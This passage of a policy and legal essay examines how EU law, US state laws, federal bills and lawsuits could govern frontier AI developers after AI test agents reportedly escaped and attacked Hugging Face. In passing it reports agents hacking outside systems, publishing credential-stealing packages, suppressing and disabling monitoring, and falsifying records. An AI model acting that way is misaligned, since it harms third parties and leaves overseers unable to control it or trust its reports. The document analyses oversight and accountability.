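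On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not be a finding against either company, but it would make the Commission take a position on a question that the Act leaves unclear.

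### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

The EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations, because these happened during tests.

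The Act's definitions add to the doubt, because together they seem to leave out a model that a company never intends to sell, however dangerous it is. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market.

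Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues for a narrower research exemption. The Act separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to reproduce a particular failure in the laboratory, but not a model that helps a company build its next product.

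Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, so size is a poor guide to whether work is scientific. Purpose is not much better, because general findings about AI often end up in products. Still, OpenAI's July tests are hard to describe as purely scientific by either standard. They measured how capable the company's models were at hacking, and the conditions turned out not to be controlled.

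The exemption for testing before release is a bigger obstacle. Pistillo argues that it ends once a company puts a system into service, which the company can do by using the system itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reading some support. If a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as on the market. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

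The Act may not cover a model that only staff in California use, because it refers to a company's own use "in the Union", although Pistillo suggests that use of the model's output in Europe could be enough. A company can also argue that it was still testing the model and had not put it to use. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption for testing, but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an unintended escape.

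The Commission may find it easier to act on GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the agents had begun exchanging messages but before they broke into Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that some lawyers think a developer's duties begin when it starts building a model for sale in Europe, even though the Commission cannot enforce them until the model is released. The Commission could then treat the escape as evidence that OpenAI had assessed the risks badly, without claiming authority over every internal test. Its case looks weaker for the unreleased model, on which most of the agents ran. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, and only if a case reaches it.

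The same uncertainty affects what developers must report. The Act requires them to report "serious incidents", but lawmakers defined the term for finished AI systems with a particular purpose, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death, serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking a company's servers may not qualify, since "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. According to Herbosch, it did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal credentials.

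### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

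California's SB 53 clearly covers the internal use of models, whereas the EU may lack authority under its Act over a model that has not been released. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. But the office can do little with these summaries and has no way to inspect the models, while the EU can inspect a model's weights.

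Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to California's law. It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold and requires them to publish their safety protocols. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which brings New York closer to having a specialist regulator. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not been enforced yet.

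Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that, according to Huxiu, lists both the development and deployment of a model as grounds for regulation. The main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a developer deploys a model, Huxiu notes. The laws reach training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. SB 53 does not require such audits.

None of the three states set up a licensing system. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this choice, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. When a developer must publish its safety framework, the attorney general, customers and staff can hold the developer to it. But developers write their own frameworks, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

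The worst incident of SB 53's first year, the Hugging Face attack, may not have been reportable. The Institute for Law & AI examined the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A third category covers catastrophes with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack injured nobody. Some of the agents falsified records, which could bring it under the fourth category, but OpenAI would have had to make that judgment about itself.

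It was also unclear whether the law covered the model. SB 53 requires reports about "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no public information shows whether the unreleased model passed that threshold. As training methods improve, developers will be able to make equally capable models with less computing power, so more of those models will fall below a threshold of this kind.

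The law also asks for very little detail in an incident report. A developer has to state briefly what happened and when, why the event meets the legal definition, and whether it had to do with the company's own use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services cannot demand a technical investigation or a second report. The regular summaries provide some of the missing information, but they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company that examines its own risks less closely has less to disclose.

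California responded with Executive Order N-9-26, which instructs state officials to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report certain events even if nobody is hurt, including when a model circumvents its controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself. Under the proposal, officials could compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and warn other developers that have the same weakness. The duty to report would apply to the company and cover any of its general models, including those still in training.

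These proposals would bring a disclosure law closer to a supervisory one. The drawbacks are that developers would have to report many minor events, and the office would need staff who could tell which ones mattered. But the changes address actual failures, and California began work on them within months. Whether the state can adopt them depends partly on Congress.

### What the federal proposals would do

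The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The bipartisan federal AI draft resembles California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish frameworks setting out the thresholds at which they judge a model to pose a catastrophic risk. The frameworks would also cover how developers secure model weights, respond to incidents, and manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Penalties would be much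 heavier than California's, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters learned in September from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill but had not agreed on who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify them.

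Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

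| Proposal | Who tests | Who can act against a model | What a court must find | Stronger state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | The developer, under its published framework | The authorities, through fines | A violation of the bill's safety requirements | Gives way for three years if it specifically regulates model development |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation | The federal government, by blocking release | Under negotiation; the company would bring the challenge | Gives way |
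| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Evaluators, without a licence | The federal government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk | Gives way in part; wording under revision |

The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill both involve the courts, but they differ over who has to go to court first. Under the Senate draft, the developer has to challenge the government's block. If a judge needs two months to decide, the developer has to keep the model off the market for that time, even if the government is mistaken, unless the judge suspends the block. Anthropic's bill instead requires the government to go to court to block a model. People can use the model during the same two months unless the judge grants an emergency order, so the public is exposed to any harm it causes in that time if the government is right.

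The word "imminent" would also matter a great deal. A government can show that a flood is imminent by measuring the river. To show that a model is about to help somebody build a weapon, it would need test results, which the developer would probably hold, and perhaps evidence about a user who has not yet acted. Courts could read the word broadly, but a standard like this suits a sudden emergency better than a risk that grows with every release. One advantage is that it would be harder for an administration to block a company's product for political reasons.

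The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed another design, in which a federal centre must test every frontier model but cannot block any of them. The Senate's terms would give the government a veto before the negotiators had agreed how it would get information about the models. A power limited to release would also not have covered most of the agents in the July attack. The House draft's powers are weaker, but they cover more of what happens inside the company.

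### Preemption as a dispute about venue

Preemption, in which national law displaces state law, determines which legislature sets the rules. Companies that face several state laws often prefer a single federal one, particularly if it is milder. Campaigners who have won in state capitals have good reason to want the states to keep setting the rules. Both groups are venue shopping, and neither group's preference for a venue shows that the rules it wants are better.

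In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which also sought to limit state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, instructed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and tied some federal broadband money to states' behaviour. It also called for a proposal that Congress create a national framework to preempt conflicting state laws. The president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

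The House draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave laws about their use in place. A document from Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Rule-making would move to Washington, while state attorneys general would keep some power to enforce the standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft turns the floor on state legislation into a ceiling, so that states could no longer add to the federal rule. His group had already run advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

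Supporters of a single national rule argue first that complying with separate state laws is expensive. Three state laws mean three sets of definitions, deadlines and officials, and fifty would be far worse. This argument is fairly weak for now, because the laws are similar and apply mainly to companies with revenue above $500 million, which can each write one framework that satisfies the strictest state. The argument would become much stronger if states began to impose incompatible requirements, such as different tests for the same risk or different conditions for release.

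Expertise is a better argument for federal oversight. The Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers, and judging whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon may require classified information that no state agency holds. California's reports go to an office that mainly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. This is a good reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a less convincing reason to forbid states from requiring developers to publish their plans or report accidents, particularly as SB 53 already allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government.

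State rules can also affect people in other states. A California rule can change a model that Texans use, although Texans have no vote in California, and a state that delays a release may delay it for the whole country. This is a serious objection to letting a state veto models, but a weaker one to requiring disclosure, which burdens Texans very little and gives them information they would not otherwise have. Californians and Texans would also share the consequences of a weak federal rule.

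State experiments reveal less about which laws work for frontier AI than they usually do for other subjects. This weakens a common argument for state authority, that states can try different laws and the country can copy what works. Researchers can compare accidents in two states with different speed limits, but the same few AI developers have to follow all the state AI laws at once, so nobody could tell which law had made them safer. States can still compare how the laws operate, for instance whether New York's specialist office gets more out of an incident report than California's emergency office does, though such comparisons are useful more for administration than for safety.

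The stronger argument is that states can act when Congress does not. Without state laws, the United States would have had no binding law written specifically for frontier developers in 2026, and Congress can still overrule a state whenever it can agree on a law. Critics usually reply that Congress may have chosen not to regulate, and that a single large state should not overrule that choice for everyone. But Congress's failure to agree is weak evidence that it wants no rules, and the 99 to 1 vote suggests that senators did not want to block state laws without replacing them.

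Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, says a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a reasonable test. The House draft does fairly well by that test against SB 53 as it now stands, since its duties are similar and its fines are larger. States would mainly lose the power to amend their laws. If California required developers to report every escape from a test environment, the draft could displace that requirement until the three years were up. SB 53 needed fixing within its first year, so three years is a long time for California to be unable to fix it.

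Congress could settle on something in between. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but it lets California apply for a waiver and lets other states copy California's standards. A similar arrangement for AI could give only the federal government the power to test and block models, while leaving states free to require reports and investigate incidents. Only one authority could then stop a developer's release, and states would still have a way to find out what went wrong if that authority failed to act.

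As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposals. Trahan issued revisions to the House draft on 19 November. Other candidates were the FRONTIER Act, from July, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, and California can go ahead with amending its own.

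## Courts

Courts can apply laws much older than frontier AI, so they do not have to wait for Congress. In autumn 2026, a group of nonprofits and the attorneys general of Florida and California asked judges to restrain AI developers, relying on general rules against deceptive business practices and public nuisance. All three cases are at an early stage.

A lawsuit can produce evidence that a company would not volunteer. Each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it, whereas a litigant could ask for internal messages about why nobody ran the monitoring software on the July tests. Much of this evidence may never reach the public, because judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential and most civil cases settle before trial.

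A judge can also order a company to do something or to stop, and can punish disobedience as contempt of court. Such an order can give powers to outside experts. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the 2002 final judgment created a committee of three technical experts who could inspect the company's source code and check its compliance. A similar committee at an AI developer would have the legal backing that independent evaluators lack.

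Courts can also award damages to people who have suffered harm, and they can review what regulators and legislatures do.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws.

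California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Despite its name, it is largely a consumer-protection law. A company that breaks another statute can also be liable under this one. A statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

The second is public nuisance law. A nuisance is something that injures health or interferes with the use of property. It is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory fouls a town's air. Public officials can ask a court to make whoever is responsible end, or "abate", the nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

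OpenAI has already published many of the facts, including the agents' escape and the missed warnings. California adds that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone, Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring.

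The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI knew and what it told people. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while deliberately removing the protections that its public models have. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own safety framework.

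That allegation could make a voluntary promise enforceable. A judge would have to decide only whether OpenAI kept the promise, not how dangerous the models were.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, abate the nuisance and give up any profits from the conduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe $88 million. Penalties for misleading statements can be even larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with each misleading communication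 counted as a separate violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. His point about other labs is a fair one about who should be in court, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

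The case also tests whether the state can get evidence out of a developer. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office began investigating after the Hugging Face attack. The office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire. California says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If California is right, the state got less by subpoena alone than METR got by agreement. Now that the state has sued, a judge can decide what OpenAI has to hand over.

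No court has ruled on any of these allegations. In the latest public development, Bonta repeated the main accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has so far replied with a statement to the press. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served with the complaint to respond in court.

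Judges have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI's situation differs from both because the models that attacked Hugging Face were mostly not on sale, and the harm came from something OpenAI was doing on its own computers. That is closer to a factory causing pollution than to a company selling a product.

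### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had filed a much broader case in the same court. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

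- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). To support this request, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the defendants'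 executives, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

The complaint's evidence is stronger on incidents than on existential threats. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds credible evidence in the complaint that AI systems get around safety controls, but calls its claims about existential threats speculative. The legal case against the five practices is also uneven. Hacking someone's computer is already illegal, although most computer-crime statutes assume a person who acts knowingly. California has no statute against building artificial general intelligence, and the defendants can argue that the legislature chose disclosure over prohibition when it passed SB 53.

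That argument is not decisive, because the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that the legislature's failure to ban a practice does not make it lawful under the Unfair Competition Law. A defendant is safe only if another statute clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim. But California judges can decline to apply this law where applying it would draw them into complex economic policy, as an appeals court did in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute about how to finance health care. Whether five companies should stop developing AI is a far larger policy question, and a San Francisco trial judge has no electoral mandate to settle it for the rest of the world.

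Florida has made a narrower request. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. The claims include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

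| | California | Four nonprofits | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI | Five developers | OpenAI and Altman |
| Main legal basis | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair competition, including a nuisance argument | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance |
| Order about development | Change unsafe practices | Stop developing and deploying new models | Build no new models without independent guardrails |
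| Position | No reported ruling | No reported ruling | Request for an injunction still pending in mid-November |

A judge could justify a conditional order like Florida's more easily than a complete freeze, because the developer could end the restriction by accepting outside checks. The court would still have to decide who does the checking and what counts as passing, and something like the Microsoft committee could help with that.

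Separate lawsuits can also produce conflicting rulings. Bot Mutiny mentions another case, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If both that case and the nonprofits' case succeeded, the companies would have broken the law by developing AI and also by agreeing to develop it more slowly. Each judge decides only the case before them, and no judge is responsible for making the rulings consistent.

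### Limits on what courts can do

Before a court hears a case, the person bringing it must have standing, meaning enough of a personal stake in the dispute. This is a serious obstacle for anyone suing over a risk that the whole public shares. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they meet this test because the dangers of the companies' models forced them to divert resources from planned work.

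The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. Federal courts are less welcoming: in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by spending money to oppose something. The nonprofits therefore have a good reason to prefer a state court, which is a clear example of venue shopping. Even there, they may still have to connect their spending to each company and practice they challenge. Work on AI hacking, for instance, might not entitle them to challenge the development of superintelligence.

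Attorneys general can sue for the public without showing that they lost anything. But the public then depends on an elected official's willingness to act, and that official may want publicity or higher office. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat, which is somewhat reassuring.

A plaintiff who has standing may still struggle to prove causation. Causation is unusually easy to prove in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI has confirmed that its agents carried it out. It would be harder to prove if a criminal used several AI models and a textbook to make a poison. Each developer could argue that the criminal would have succeeded without its model, or that the criminal's own decision was the real cause. The victims would need the developers' records just to learn which models had helped.

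Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual rules for proving who caused a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff could not tell which manufacturer had made the drug her mother took in pregnancy, so the California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That solution worked because the drug was the same whoever made it, but AI models differ in their capabilities and in how well their safeguards work. A better remedy for AI might be to require developers to keep detailed logs and to let courts assume that any missing logs would have counted against the developer. Somebody would still have to check the logs, since METR found that agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts it read.

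Judges rarely know much about machine learning. Courts routinely handle similar gaps in cases about medicine and engineering, where each side calls expert witnesses and the judge can appoint a neutral expert. This works reasonably well when the experts share a settled body of knowledge. Experts on frontier AI disagree about basic questions, and many of the best-informed work for the defendants or used to. A judge can more easily decide whether OpenAI turned on a monitoring system than whether any company could safely build a superintelligence. California's case depends mostly on questions like the first, and the nonprofits' case depends partly on questions like the second.

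Court delay is a harder problem for AI than for most industries. Santa Clara County began the California lead-paint case in 2000, and the companies settled it in 2019 for $305 million. A frontier model would be out of date long before a case that long reached trial. A temporary injunction is much faster, but perhaps not fast enough. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, and Florida asked for an injunction three days later. The pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of California's complaint. Florida's request had been pending for more than six weeks when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-November.

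A private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction in California must usually also post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A bond covering even a few days of a freeze on five of the world's most valuable AI businesses could be far more than a nonprofit can afford. Public authorities are exempt, which is another reason an attorney general is better placed to ask for a quick order.

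Suing over a disaster that has not happened is also difficult. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts. California courts can act against a threatened nuisance, and the Unfair Competition Law applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in a prohibited practice, but the main difficulty is evidence. Amodei's 25% is an estimate about the whole future of AI. A judge could not infer from it how much danger one company's next model would pose, or how much an order against five companies would reduce the danger if others continued development.

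An earlier plaintiff tried to put the burden of proof on the developer. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a federal lawsuit that sought to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate the safety measures it had called for. Legislatures often impose this burden, for example on companies that want to sell a new medicine, but judges normally leave it with whoever asks for a court order.

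Lawsuits based on a company's own warnings may also make executives less candid. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Florida's request uses OpenAI's safety warnings as evidence against the company. Staying silent about a known danger is also legally risky, because victims can sue over the failure to warn. Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use improvements a company makes to its precautions after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, but no similar rule protects an executive who predicts a catastrophe in an interview.

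### Liability as deterrence

Damages can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The company can also choose the precaution itself, using knowledge that no regulator has.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety rules set in advance. Liability works better where companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better where a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or where it might escape a lawsuit because the harm is widespread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

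Frontier AI fits all of these descriptions except perhaps the one about cost. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, and that following regulations should not automatically protect a company from being sued.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A company with $3 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $3 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra $7 billion in harm. It therefore takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity.

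Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. These numbers are illustrative. The precaution saves society an average of

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year,

which is twice what it costs. But suppose the developer can pay at most $3 billion, and only half of the lawsuits over such a harm would succeed. The precaution then saves the developer only

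0.01 × 0.5 × $3 billion = $15 million a year.

A developer that cared only about money would not take the precaution. The next table varies the two assumptions.

| Most the developer can pay | Lawsuits that succeed | Yearly saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Half | $15 million |
| $3 billion | All | $30 million |
| $10 billion | Half | $50 million |
| $10 billion | All | $100 million |

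Better courts alone would not solve the problem. Even if every lawsuit succeeded, a developer with $3 billion would save $20 million less than it spent on the precaution. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would just break even if half the lawsuits succeeded. Google could pay that much, but some imaginable disasters would cost more than any company could pay. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic telling investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

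These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing. Taking the precaution would therefore remove the developer's whole expected bill of 0.02 × 0.5 × $3 billion, or $30 million. That is twice the saving under strict liability but less than $50 million. Shavell found the same general pattern: a negligence rule can lead a company with limited assets to be careful in some cases where strict liability cannot, provided courts can tell what reasonable care is. The standard of reasonable care for frontier AI is still unsettled.

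A regulator can avoid the problem by penalising the missing precaution before a disaster happens. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing the omission, any fine above $100 million would make the precaution worthwhile, and a company with $3 billion could pay a fine of that size. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would be far too little if the omission counted as one violation. The House draft's $1 million a day would reach $365 million over a year, which would be enough.

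Courts could also award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something much worse, as Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the same precaution also cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 20% to 10%. If courts awarded $700 million for each such accident, the precaution would save the developer a further $35 million a year (0.1 × 0.5 × $700 million). That would bring the total savings to $50 million, which is what the precaution costs, so any larger award would make it worth taking.

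The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. The punitive damages in the example would be within that limit, at six times the harm. An attack that did little measurable damage would support only a small award, however alarming it was.

The Florida Attorney General's Office is trying another form of deterrence by asking the court to hold Altman personally liable. An executive's fortune would add little to what a frontier company can pay, but personal liability might change the decisions of someone who would otherwise bear only a small share of the company's losses.

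### What earlier cases have settled

Earlier lawsuits against AI companies mostly concern people who used chatbots. Tech Justice Law says in *Ensuring AI Safety* that it filed the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company in autumn 2024, on behalf of Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The defendants included the company, its founders and Google.

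In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. That part of the ruling bears most directly on oversight of development, because it suggests that liability can extend beyond the company that sells an app to the supplier of the underlying technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

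In *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) count seven new product-liability lawsuits against OpenAI that month. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the legal theories in one such case and several similar ones as untested. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users.

These cases give developers a reason to test products before release, and they may bring out documents about how the companies trained those products. They are less useful for overseeing development itself, because product liability generally applies only after a product has reached and injured someone. OpenAI never put most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face on the market. Neither of the November lawsuits would compensate Hugging Face directly, and to seek compensation it would probably have to rely on negligence or computer intrusion law.

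A smaller dispute is relevant to California's claim that OpenAI misled the public. On 6 November 2026 a federal magistrate judge dismissed part of a case over Anthropic's advertising of how much use customers get from its expensive subscriptions, but let the rest continue. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes the judge's finding that the advertising was "plausibly misleading". A court can easily measure how much use a customer got, but a phrase such as "robust monitoring" is harder to test, and companies often defend vague claims as mere sales talk, so California will have a better case where OpenAI promised something specific.

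### Courts as a check on regulators

Developers can also ask courts to strike down rules made by legislatures and regulators. In *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, valuable because nobody else can see them. It also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information.

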